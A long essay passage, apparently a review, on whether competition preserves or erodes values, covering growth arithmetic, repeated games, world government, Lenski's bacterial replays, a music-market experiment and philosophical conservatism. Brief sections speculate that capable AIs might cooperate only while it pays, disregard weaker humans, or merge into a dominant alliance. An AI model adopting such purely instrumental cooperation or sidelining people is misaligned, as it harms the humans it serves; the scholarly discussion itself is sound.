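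The calculation also assumes that growth continues at a steady rate for thousands of years. If humanity's energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years. At that point, the group that rests would still be more than a third as large as its rival. Further growth would require travel to other stars. The volume that settlers can reach grows only as the cube of time, so a handicap in speed wouldn't compound. If two groups expand into separate empty regions and one travels 0.1 per cent more slowly, it always holds 99.7 per cent as much space as the other. Hanson makes a similar calculation, in which a second wave at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed reaches about half its volume. But if the two groups are racing for the same places, the faster one can still surround the slower.

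The end of growth could either save the slower group, the people who rest, or eliminate them, depending on how secure their property is. Without that security, they can lose ground even when the total is fixed. On a rock completely covered in lichen, a kind that spreads slightly faster still replaces a slower one. The ratio of the slower kind to the faster can keep falling as exp(−*dt*) until the slower kind is gone. Crowding can even speed this up if it makes everybody poorer and leaves them less to spare.

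Postponing a value limits the loss by shortening *t*, the time over which the group falls behind. If the group observes its day of rest for 200 years and then suspends it until the contest ends, it falls 18 per cent behind and stays there. But if the contest lasts another thousand years, about forty generations never have a day of rest, and the value survives only for the people alive when the contest ends.

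The day of rest may not slow the group's growth at all. Rested workers may make fewer mistakes, or meet on their day off and learn to trust one another. If resting raises growth, the same compounding favours the group. Whether competition wears a value away or spreads it depends on the sign of *d*, and there is reason to think *d* has been positive for many of the values people care about most.

### How competition could produce kindness

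In a talk in December 2025, Millidge objected that the erosion view has trouble explaining how humans came to have values. Our ancestors lived under harsh competition for a very long time and became a species that forms friendships and cares about justice. He also pointed to plankton, which drift in a fairly uniform ocean and compete fiercely for sunlight, yet no single perfect kind has replaced the others. Each kind has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything, and when one becomes very common, its enemies benefit more from specialising against it.

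Millidge mainly argues that competition creates cooperation. Ten people who trust one another can usually defeat ten who don't, so selection favours whatever holds a group together. Affection makes people help friends who may later help them. Anger makes them punish cheats even when letting the matter drop would be easier. He defends envy too, because it turns people against anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Societies later built more abstract ideas, such as duty, honour and charity, on these feelings and taught those ideas to children. He thinks liberalism spread for similar reasons, by letting people who disagreed about religion work and trade together.

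Millidge is less impressed by slack, meaning spare resources that let people do things that don't help them compete. Alexander's readers tend to see slack as where values survive. Millidge replies that without selection, traits mostly drift, and that drift rarely leads to anything people would admire. The two views are compatible if people use slack to indulge tastes that selection gave their ancestors, such as a taste for singing.

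Several commenters on the talk thought he expected too much. One pointed out that evolution could have produced different social animals, with instincts as unlike ours as a crab's leg is unlike a mouse's. Another said that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. A third noted that competition had produced kindness mainly among humans of similar power. Humans treat other animals less kindly, and machines could come to treat humans the same way.

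The most important objection is that someone can behave like a friend without caring about the other person. A salesman may remember his clients' birthdays because he likes them, because he has learned that it is good for business, or because he works out each year whether a card will make him money. If the cards stop making money, only the salesman who likes his clients has a reason to continue. Humans evolved to like their friends, partly because evolution couldn't equip them to calculate the benefits of cooperating in every case. An AI that can plan well might cooperate for as long as it benefited, without valuing anyone. In the discussion, a defender of the talk accepted that competition does not always produce goodness, and claimed only that it can and that it did in humans.

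Millidge himself lists six conditions for cooperative values to develop:

1. Many agents have roughly equal power.
2. They can gain by dealing with one another.
3. Cheating is possible, but others can prevent or punish it.
4. Agents remember past dealings and have reputations.
5. They can communicate well.
6. They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

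AIs would probably have better memory and communication, since they could store more and might exchange thoughts directly. It is much less certain that they would be equal in power. Millidge distinguishes an agent stronger than any other, which still needs allies because the rest can unite against it, from one stronger than all the others together, which doesn't. Even if the machines were roughly equal among themselves, humans might be too weak or slow to matter to any alliance. Millidge suggests linking human brains to computers so that people could take part, although one commenter expected humans to die out before such cooperation developed.

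Gains from trade could also shrink. People want many things at different times, so two of them can nearly always find something to exchange. A machine that cares only about paperclips has less to offer one that cares only about staplers. They could still agree to merge into one machine that pursues both aims, weighted by how strong each machine was. But merging would leave no separate parties to develop loyalty or fairness toward each other.

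If monitoring improved until machines could read each other's thoughts, cheating might become impossible, and they would no longer need honesty, anger or forgiveness as habits. Millidge thinks this might be a good thing even though many human values would disappear. The condition about calculation could also fail, since a machine able to predict the consequences of each theft would have no use for a rule against stealing. Behaviour in both cases might look very civilised, but anyone who values trust for itself, and not only for the peace it brings, would lose a great deal.

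### Many possible moral orders

Millidge relies on a standard result about repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both cheat and get 1 point each.

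Now suppose that after every round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, and that each player will cooperate until the other cheats and then cheat forever. A player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points in total. One who cheats at once gets 5 and then 1 in each later round, which comes to 5 + 9 = 14. Cheating is now a mistake. With a chance δ of another round, cooperation pays if

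3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least one half. That is why a shopkeeper often treats regular customers better than tourists.

The same threat can enforce worse arrangements. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, while in even-numbered rounds Ann cooperates and Ben cheats her. Ann averages 1.5 points a round and Ben 4. If either departs from this pattern, both cheat forever. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, Ann expects about 15.8 points at the start if she accepts the arrangement and 14 if she cheats immediately. Even in the rounds when Ben cheats her, she does better by cooperating than by cheating, so she puts up with being exploited.

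The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves. In this game each player can guarantee 1 point a round, so these patterns include equal sharing, mild exploitation and severe exploitation. The best strategy depends on what the other players do. Against someone who always cheats, no strategy scores higher than cheating every time. Millidge therefore overstates the case in calling forgiving tit-for-tat, which repays cheating with cheating but sometimes lets it go, the optimal strategy.

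In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment by a whole group can stabilise cooperation in large groups, or almost any other behaviour. Imagine a village of 20 families with a custom that costs each family 5 coins a year. If a family breaks the custom, each of the other 19 takes a coin from it. They do the same to any family that refuses to join in the punishment. A family that breaks the custom saves 5 coins but loses 19, so every family keeps it, and while they do, nobody bears the burden of punishing anyone.

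None of this depends on what the custom is. It could be feeding widows or driving them out, and it need not benefit anyone. For a long time, many European gentlemen risked death in duels because they would have lost their reputations if they refused. The result also doesn't explain how a custom starts, which may depend on an accident or one persuasive person.

Competition between groups then removes some customs. If one village spends 5 coins per family on a useless ceremony and the next spends them on a better well, the second will probably grow faster. But this selection removes only customs that put a village at a serious disadvantage, and cruel customs may not. Millidge notes that liberal societies did better than most of their rivals in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Some of them also kept slaves or ruled colonies by force, and we can't tell from a single success which of their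 practices helped. The folk theorem and the result about punishment therefore support part of Millidge's view and part of the opposing one. Competition can sustain fairness and affection, but it can also sustain moral orders that people today would hate, and a group's early history may determine which it gets.

### Agreements and central authority

If unguided competition could end that badly, people might try to restrain it. Carlsmith distinguishes two cases that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons, so both can gain from an agreement if they can trust it. Locusts would gain nothing from one, so an agreement alone can't restrain them.

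Assadi gives real examples of agreement without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along one place each day so everybody had a turn at the best ones. They checked on each other and needed no outside power to enforce the rules. Many countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

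Agreements between rivals are harder when a deal changes their relative strength. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed land 60 to 40 and avoid the losses of fighting, but the stronger state may use its new land to demand more later. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as large deposits that a state forfeits if it breaks a treaty, or robots that rivals build together to enforce one. The robots would have to be trustworthy themselves. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking code for a hypothetical disarmament inspection, and the winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead. Some writers expect AIs to solve this problem by reading each other's code, but Assadi replies that neural networks may be almost as hard to read as brains.

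Bostrom looks for a remedy that also works on people who don't want to cooperate. One option is to prevent harmful types of mind from arising. Reliable copying could stop accidental changes, and a person about to alter his own mind could give a trusted friend, or a copy of his earlier self, the power to undo it. But learning and new combinations of modules could still produce types that nobody expected, and some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Preventing every dangerous change might require forbidding people to change at all.

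Bostrom therefore prefers to change which types succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support people who keep whole, conscious minds. Suppose these people own a share *p* of an economy, and their way of life lowers the yearly growth of their wealth by *d*. If everyone else pays a yearly wealth tax of *pd* and the money goes to these people, both groups' wealth grows at the same rate. With *p* at one half and *d* at 0.1 per cent, the tax is only 0.05 per cent.

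But the whole economy also grows 0.05 per cent more slowly than a neighbour where nobody pays for the costly way of life. After 10,000 years it would be less than 1 per cent of the neighbour's size. Bostrom concludes that a local policy only moves the competition from people to states, and that the only lasting solution is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a powerful machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everybody enforces. A singleton wouldn't have to eliminate its less pleasant members, such as unconscious robots, which could make everyone richer as long as they didn't take over.

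He considers whether people could manage without a singleton by buying the future they want. A million people might each want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future. But each knows that his own contribution would make almost no difference, so he spends the money on something else, and nobody pays for that future.

Millidge describes how a central power might arise without anyone planning it. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province must worry that the general will want to be pharaoh, and such problems have limited the size of empires. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. If joining a large alliance of minds becomes more attractive than staying out, the alliance may grow until it includes everybody. Millidge hopes that its values would appeal to many members, since they would have to agree to join. He also expects some members to start reproducing at the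 expense of the whole, as cancer cells do.

Restraint may have to begin before people spread out. In a 1998 mailing-list message to Wei Dai, Hanson pointed out that settlers who slip ahead of the colonisation wave are very hard to catch, because the effort needed to catch them rises roughly exponentially with their lead. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay settling distant space until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal. Hanson (2008) likewise argues that which kinds of descendants prevail depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

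Assadi adds another way out, a strong advantage for defenders. Before ships could reach them, the most isolated islanders in the Indian Ocean could go on foraging whatever farmers did elsewhere. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way. He argues that avoiding an unchosen future requires a world government, strong agreements or such a defensive advantage. The chance of an unchosen future is therefore at least

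P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier remedies have failed. Estimates of 70, 60 and 50 per cent, for example, give at least 21 per cent. To bring this minimum below 1 per cent with three equal estimates, each would have to be under about 22 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and they leave out the chance of earlier extinction. If Millidge is right, some of the unchosen futures could also be fairly good.

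### The dangers of restraint

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, despite the risks. He compares a power that destroys possible rivals before they can grow to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Limits on reproduction, technology, weapons and space travel could all serve the same purpose, and all give somebody great power over everyone else.

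He warns that people who favour such limits tend to imagine a wise authority imposing them. They might instead get a tyranny, or a merely incompetent authority, like a guild that does poor work and keeps better craftsmen out. Bostrom also admits that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. When an ordinary government makes mistakes, people can compare it with its neighbours and sometimes leave, but they could do neither under a single world authority.

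It may not even be possible to keep control for long enough. Selection happens among firms, ideas and factions as well as states, and Carlsmith asks whether an authority would have to stop all of it. The authority would also have to keep its own aims from drifting without stopping people from learning. Assadi notes that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. A civilisation that succeeded might also meet aliens who had never restrained themselves, though Carlsmith guesses there may be none close enough to matter.

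How much of this danger is worth accepting depends partly on how bad the alternative would be. Carlsmith thinks a world of unrestrained competition could be terrible, but he doesn't assume it would be empty. Any mind able to understand itself might be conscious, and constant rivalry might produce variety, as it does in nature, along with a great deal of suffering.

Mild restraints are safer in one respect, since people can repeal a small tax if it turns out to be a mistake. But a law that is easy to repeal gives little protection over thousands of years, and the people it holds back have the strongest reason to get rid of it.

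## What happens when the same selection is run more than once

Nobody can rerun the history of farming or liberal government to see whether it would turn out the same way. Biologists can run such a test with bacteria, by putting identical populations into identical flasks and comparing them thousands of generations later. Sociologists have run a similar test with pop songs, and computer scientists have compared programs that learned from the same data. These experiments are far simpler than a civilisation, but they are the closest we have to a test of whether one selection pressure leads to one result.

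### Twelve flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Each lives in its own flask of broth, with a little glucose as food. Every day someone in the laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in six to seven generations. No bacteria pass between populations, and the conditions never change. The populations can still diverge, as Blount (2017) explains in *Replaying evolution*, because different mutations arise in each flask, and even a useful one disappears if its carrier isn't in the 1 per cent that moves on.

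The pressure in the flasks is mainly to grow quickly on glucose. Biologists measure fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete against their ancestor. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. All twelve populations evolved larger cells. Useful mutations appeared in many of the same genes, although the exact DNA changes were rarely the same.

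The populations differ more in ways that the experiment doesn't test. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that, after 2,000 generations, changes in fitness on two other sugars, maltose and lactose, varied about a hundred times as much between populations as those on glucose. A value that has no effect on competition might likewise differ widely between civilisations that compete about equally well. But an untested trait can also disappear everywhere. All twelve populations lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that their broth doesn't contain.

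Nearly equal fitness would not protect these populations if they had to share a flask. If one were 3 per cent fitter than another, it would double about 6.8 times a day while the slower one doubled 6.6 times. The ratio of faster to slower would rise by about 15 per cent a day and about 64-fold in a month. All twelve populations have lasted because nobody mixes them. The experiment therefore shows that one pressure can produce several results, but not that those results could survive competition with one another.

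In one population, though, two lineages of bacteria have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations. One is better at taking up glucose, and the other is better at using acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release, so each has a food on which it does best.

### The flask that turned cloudy

In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the others because it held several times as many cells. Its bacteria had begun to feed on citrate, which the broth had contained from the start to help them take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't bring citrate into the cell when oxygen is present, and biologists treat this inability as a defining trait of the species. The other populations still hadn't evolved this ability after 65,000 generations, although it would have given them a large new supply of food.

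There were two plausible explanations for the change. It might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations, and the bacteria survive freezing. Blount thawed bacteria from many points in this population's past and started new populations from them to see which would evolve the ability again. If the first explanation was right, the early bacteria should have evolved it as often as the late ones.

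The work took him most of three years and more than 40 trillion cells. Citrate feeding evolved again 17 times, always in populations descended from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. He found no case among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. If every cell had been equally likely to make the change, the chance of finding none of the 17 cases among these 17.4 trillion cells would have been roughly 1 in 10,000. Mutations that arose by generation 20,000 had evidently made citrate feeding easier to evolve, though it was still very rare.

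Later research explained much of what had happened. Early in the population's history, some bacteria evolved to eat glucose faster but leaked acetate. Others then evolved to live on the acetate and improved at it through further mutations. Cells process acetate and citrate by the same chemical pathway, so bacteria that had adapted to acetate were also ready to use citrate if they could import it. At about generation 31,000, one of them accidentally duplicated a piece of DNA, which switched on the gene for importing citrate. Some of the other eleven populations had one or both of the first two acetate mutations, but none had the third. Without that third mutation, using citrate disrupts the cell's metabolism and does more harm than good.

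The strength of competition mattered too. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, link the innovation to a time when competition from other mutations had subsided. The ability to feed on citrate would have been slightly useful even to the original ancestor, but in the early years other bacteria were making much larger gains on glucose and would have outcompeted any weak citrate feeder. Weak citrate feeders could last long enough to improve only once such gains had become rare. Fierce competition can thus eliminate an option that brings little benefit at first and a great deal later.

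Critics have pointed out that citrate feeding can evolve much faster under other conditions. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that it evolved several times independently within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only source of carbon, through genetic changes similar to the one in Lenski's flask. This limits what one can conclude from the replays but doesn't contradict them, since Lenski's bacteria always had glucose as well. If the pressure is direct and strong enough, a result that looked like an accident can become routine. Determinists make a similar claim about technologies that offer large and immediate advantages.

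Given enough time, the other eleven populations might also evolve the ability to eat citrate. Blount's 2011 dissertation describes a study of bryozoans, tiny colonial sea animals, which found that two new structures appeared 22 and 33 million years after the spines they developed from. Yet both structures evolved several times independently, so history may have affected only their timing. In a civilisation, a long delay could still matter a great deal to the people who lived through it.

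The citrate feeders' relatives, which couldn't use citrate, survived in the same flask for more than 10,000 generations, living on glucose and on substances that the citrate feeders released. They then died out, as Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*. Ten thousand generations take a little over four years in the laboratory, but would take humans about a quarter of a million years. Even very long coexistence is therefore weak evidence that both types will persist indefinitely.

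### Other organisms

In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. They chose the studies for variety and didn't attempt a formal statistical summary. In most cases, populations that started out the same and lived in the same conditions evolved in broadly similar ways. They resembled one another most in overall fitness, less in physical traits and least in genes. There were exceptions. In one experiment, five populations of algae living with extra carbon dioxide responded in two starkly different ways.

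Selection can also make different populations more alike. In one study, biologists moved bacteria from each of Lenski's flasks from glucose to maltose after 2,000 generations. Their fitness varied greatly at first, but after another 1,000 generations they were about equally fit. This doesn't always happen, and Blount and colleagues conclude that selection becomes less able to remove differences the longer populations have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

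The most successful variant in the short run may not win in the end. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage died out although it had been fitter than its rival early on. Biologists reran the contest from frozen samples and found that the eventual winners were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits, an advantage not included in the early measure of fitness. Anyone who ranks technological paths by how well they compete over a few decades could likewise overlook their potential for later improvement.

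Some natural cases resemble these experiments but are less controlled. On each of four large Caribbean islands, small lizards called anoles evolved into a similar set of types, including short-legged ones that live on twigs and long-legged ones that run on the ground. The twig lizards of one island are usually more closely related to its other anoles than to twig lizards elsewhere, so the same types must have evolved several times. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean also spread into new habitats, but they evolved a different set of types. The two groups had different ancestors, and their islands may also differ in ways that nobody has noticed.

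Even when two species evolve the same way of life, they may evolve different anatomy for it. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both eat grubs from inside dead wood. The woodpecker uses its beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. Someone who knew only that the forest contained grubs could have predicted that some animal would eat them, but not whether it would be a bird or a mammal.

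Lists of such cases can't show how often evolution repeats itself. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators faced similar conditions without evolving them. Elephants and chameleons each evolved their peculiar way of life only once. Lists of inventions that several people made independently have the same weakness.

Getting the same result repeatedly also doesn't prove that it was the best available. Blount's dissertation cites an experiment with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs with no evolutionary history reached many different successful designs, even in a very simple environment, while programs with a long history were more limited in what they could evolve into. Related species may therefore evolve the same solution because they inherited the same limits, even though better solutions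 exist.

A contingent result can still be a likely one. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* uses "contingency" for a mutation that becomes useful only after certain others. Once those others are in place, the mutation may be very likely. For example, people rarely buy a cot before they expect a baby, but most expectant parents buy one. The paper finds that this kind of contingency is frequent and that separate populations still evolve very similarly.

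### The same songs in eight worlds

Unlike bacteria in separate flasks, people copy one another's choices. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how this copying affects which songs succeed. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any of the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

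Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the first group, where nobody could see other people's choices.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose alone. The hits also differed from world to world. To measure this, the researchers averaged the differences in a song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song had 2 per cent of downloads in one world, 5 in another and 8 in a third, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 points, and the average 4. With 48 songs, an equal share would be about 2 per cent. The average difference was larger between worlds than between random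 halves of the group that chose alone, so sampling luck can't explain all of it.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, songs appeared in random order with their download counts beside them. The second time, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top. This made other people's choices more prominent, and the results became more unequal and harder to predict.

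Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable shares of downloads, since a good song could become a huge hit or a modest one. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable rankings. A later repeat with 2,930 people, whose backgrounds and tastes differed from those of the first participants, gave similar results.

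The seven other worlds show that the winning song's success wasn't inevitable. Someone who saw only one world would probably think it was, because the song would be far ahead and most people would seem to agree that it was good. Historians have only one world to study, so they should be careful about inferring that an institution or a technology prevailed because it was the best.

People often adopt a moral view partly because those around them hold it, so values may spread more like songs than like mutations. But the worlds in the experiment didn't compete with each other, and their tastes in songs had no effect on their survival. The experiment shows how far copying can make tastes diverge under those conditions. If tastes had affected survival, competition between the worlds might have removed some of the differences. Salganik and colleagues also list reasons to expect larger effects in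 real markets, where advertising and critics influence people more than a download count does.

### Equal scores in machine learning

Machine-learning programs also go through a kind of selection. Training repeatedly adjusts a program, keeping changes that improve its performance on a set of examples, and developers then test it on examples it hasn't seen. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and co-authors reported that programs with equal test scores could behave differently under new conditions. Some had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For example, two programs might each recognise 95 out of 100 ordinary photographs of animals, but in fog one might recognise 80 and the other 60, because one relied on outlines and the other on the colour of the fur.

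The same thing happened with the bacteria that performed alike on glucose but differently on maltose. In both cases, selection could remove only the differences that its test revealed. Once developers know about the problem, they can add foggy photographs to the test so that fewer programs pass, but a civilisation can't test itself in advance against conditions that nobody has thought of.

There is also evidence that separately trained programs become more alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as programs become more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even if one has learned from pictures and another from text. This supports the view that the world leads capable minds to describe it in similar ways. But, as Taylor argued about ideal reasoners, minds that agree about the facts can still want different things.

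### From flasks to civilisations

The evidence from bacteria is relevant to civilisations only if something like natural selection acts on them. Blount and colleagues doubt this, and write that natural selection "has no clear analog in human history". If they are right, history should be even less repeatable than evolution, because it lacks the main force that makes separate populations alike. Dafoe and others who think that military and economic rivalry selects among societies would disagree. But even if rivalry does this, the history of states needn't be as repeatable as that of millions of bacteria competing for the same sugar, because states are few, change their methods within a single lifetime, and copy one another.

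People copy each other's technology, which makes it more uniform than the flasks would suggest, because the other eleven populations of bacteria could not copy the one that ate citrate. People can also look ahead, as Clancy noted, so an engineer who noticed the citrate could accept years of losses while she looked for a way to use it. Planning helps people find the most competitive technology, which may reduce the number of paths. It also lets them aim for a different path before the obvious one becomes too expensive to leave.

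Trade, travel and war now connect most of the world, so present societies are more like bacteria in one flask than bacteria in twelve separate flasks. Different ways of life could survive together if each did something the others didn't, like the glucose and acetate specialists, or if some protection kept them apart. Settlements around distant stars would be more like separate flasks. Their shared inheritance should make them similar at first, but the longer they were separated, the less reliably selection would make them converge.

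The experiments support the idea that nearly equal success can accompany large differences in other traits. Growth on maltose and the popularity of a song can stand for traits that selection leaves open, but none of the experiments measures anything like the worth of a civilisation. Whether civilisations under the same selection would differ in kindness or freedom depends on how much these affect competition, and the bacterial experiments provide no evidence about that.

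The number of trials also matters. Suppose that we begin with no idea how likely an outcome is, and treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the outcome then occurs in *k* out of *n* independent runs, the chance that it will occur in the next run is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

For larger cells, which evolved in all twelve of Lenski's populations, the formula gives 13/14, or about 93 per cent. For citrate feeding, which evolved in one, it gives 2/14, or about 14 per cent. Human civilisation has run only once, so for any feature that we know only from that run, such as the spread of liberal government, the formula gives 2/3, compared with our guess of 1/2 before looking.

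## The case for preferring paths that keep present values

Even if one selection pressure leaves several technological paths open, people still need a reason to prefer a path that keeps more of what they value now. At least four arguments provide one. They rest on different premises and support different kinds of continuity, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

### Keeping what already exists

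The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a kind of conservatism in *Rescuing conservatism*. He described a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. One of his examples is All Souls College in Oxford. Cohen thought that even if the college could promote research better by becoming a different kind of institution, it should remain the kind it is, though it need not stay exactly the same.

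Cohen starts from the premise that people should value particular things, not only the amount of value in them. Somebody who would swap a valuable thing for any slightly better one doesn't value it in this way. People therefore have a reason to keep what exists, regardless of how much value it contains. Love is the most familiar example. A man who would leave his wife for a slightly kinder and funnier woman seems to love only her qualities. Cohen adds that people have special ties to some things and should accept some things as given.

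He applied this to human nature. He imagined a man replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene ghastly. He was even reluctant to let genetic engineers remove envy, because human faults are part of what makes people the creatures we cherish.

The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints Cohen's essay, expresses it as a condition. If *v* is the value a thing contains and Δ is the extra weight it gets for existing, people should replace *x* with *y* only if

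*v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*) > Δ(*x*).

If *x* is worth 10 and the extra weight is 3, a replacement worth 12 isn't good enough, but one worth 14 is.

Bader's main objection is that the replacement will get the same extra weight once it exists. Before the change, people count what they have as 13 and the replacement as 12, so they regret the prospect. Afterwards they compare 13 with 15 and should be pleased. The bias can also entrench mistakes. If somebody wrongly chooses the replacement worth 12, it then counts as 15, so the one worth 14 is no longer good enough to displace it. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that had carelessly discarded present values would have a reason to keep whatever it had adopted instead.

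To fix this, Bader drops the extra points and says that existing things have a status people must respect. A teacher shouldn't replace a slow pupil with a quicker one to raise the class average, and the reason doesn't depend on adding marks to the slow pupil's score. This version avoids the arithmetic, but it needs an account of which things have that status.

Philosophers disagree about that account. Samuel Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, describes a painter who cares about making particular new pictures but has no great interest in preserving old ones, so valuing particular things doesn't by itself make someone a conservative. Scheffler thinks the wish to preserve comes from what it is to value something. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, argues instead that preservation can be good for the thing preserved. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism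 and Justified Attachment*, bases the case for preservation on people's attachments, which are painful to break, and on the contentment of accepting what one has.

The disagreement matters most when the valued thing is already gone. Suppose somebody replaced All Souls last week with a marginally better college, and pressing a button would bring the old one back. Nebel and Quigley think a conservative should want to press it, but Cohen's original bias would favour keeping the new college. Quigley also expects the reason to press it to weaken over time. If he is right, people alive during a technological transition have a strong reason to resist losing their way of life, but their descendants have much less reason to restore it.

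*Conservatism Reconsidered*, by O'Brien, isolates the bias by comparing two histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at some moment. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for an endless time in both, so anyone who prefers the second history objects to destruction as such. Quigley doubts that this preference is strong enough to explain why nearly everybody is somewhat conservative. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that a thing's history can add to its value, which explains many of Cohen's cases more simply. The old college, for example, may be worth more than the new one.

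All of these cases concern particular things, and honesty is not a particular thing in the way a college is. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, raise a similar difficulty about human nature. The people who exist now are individuals, and future people don't yet exist to be preserved. Cohen's argument therefore most clearly supports continuity of lineage. It extends to values when they belong to something with its own history, such as a legal tradition or a religious order, but it gives no direct reason to want unrelated beings in another galaxy to be honest.

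Preferring paths that keep present values doesn't rule out change. All Souls could replace its quills with computers and still be the same college, but it might not be if the fellows turned the chapel into a gym. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it doesn't break people's sense of a shared heritage, and admit that the idea is hard to make precise. Slowness isn't enough, since a glass tower in the middle of the quad would be just as incongruous if the builders took fifty years over it. Pugh and colleagues also distinguish improving a thing from replacing it. A husband who takes a drug to reduce his pathological envy and save his marriage may be conserving what he values most. Human enhancement could count as improvement if it built on existing lives, but an automated economy that displaced everybody would be a replacement.

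### Needing successors

Scheffler's argument concerns what people's lives would be worth if nobody came after them. In an earlier book, *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, nobody dies early, but no more children are born. Much of what people do would seem to lose its point. A researcher who expects a cure for cancer to take a century would have little reason to continue, and a novelist might wonder whom she was writing for. Meijers and Wolters, in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, report his conclusion that extinction would greatly reduce people's ability to lead lives of value even now.

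The argument has three premises when applied to technological paths:

1. Many present projects depend for part of their worth on later people continuing or enjoying them.
2. People have good reason to want these projects to be worthwhile.
3. Only successors who share some present values can continue or enjoy them.

People therefore have a reason to prefer paths with such successors, and this reason doesn't require adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Scheffler names other attachments that support the same preference, including love of humanity and a kind of reciprocity, since later people depend on us to exist and we depend on them for some of the value of our lives.

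The first premise is open to challenge. A good dinner with friends would still be good if it were one of the last, and people might care for one another more tenderly. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) disputes Scheffler's suggestion that people value the future even more than the present. Another difficulty is that everything ends eventually. Scheffler discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because the end is so far away. If a distant end doesn't spoil our projects, perhaps a distant change of values doesn't either.

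A defender can reply that some projects do depend on successors, even if dinners don't, and that each generation will need successors of its own. This supports a chain in which each generation continues much of what the last one cared about. But the first and last generations in the chain may still care about very different things. If every generation keeps 95 per cent of the projects it inherits, about 60 per cent of today's will survive after ten generations and about 13 per cent after forty, even though no generation will have abandoned the one before it.

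Scheffler's argument therefore supports continuity of content over centuries better than over millions of years. It also favours different successors for different projects. Someone who has spent his life perfecting a recipe needs successors who eat, but a mathematician might be happy for artificial minds to finish her proof, and a cancer researcher could accept successors who have no bodies and so cannot get cancer.

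### Which values people have reason to trust

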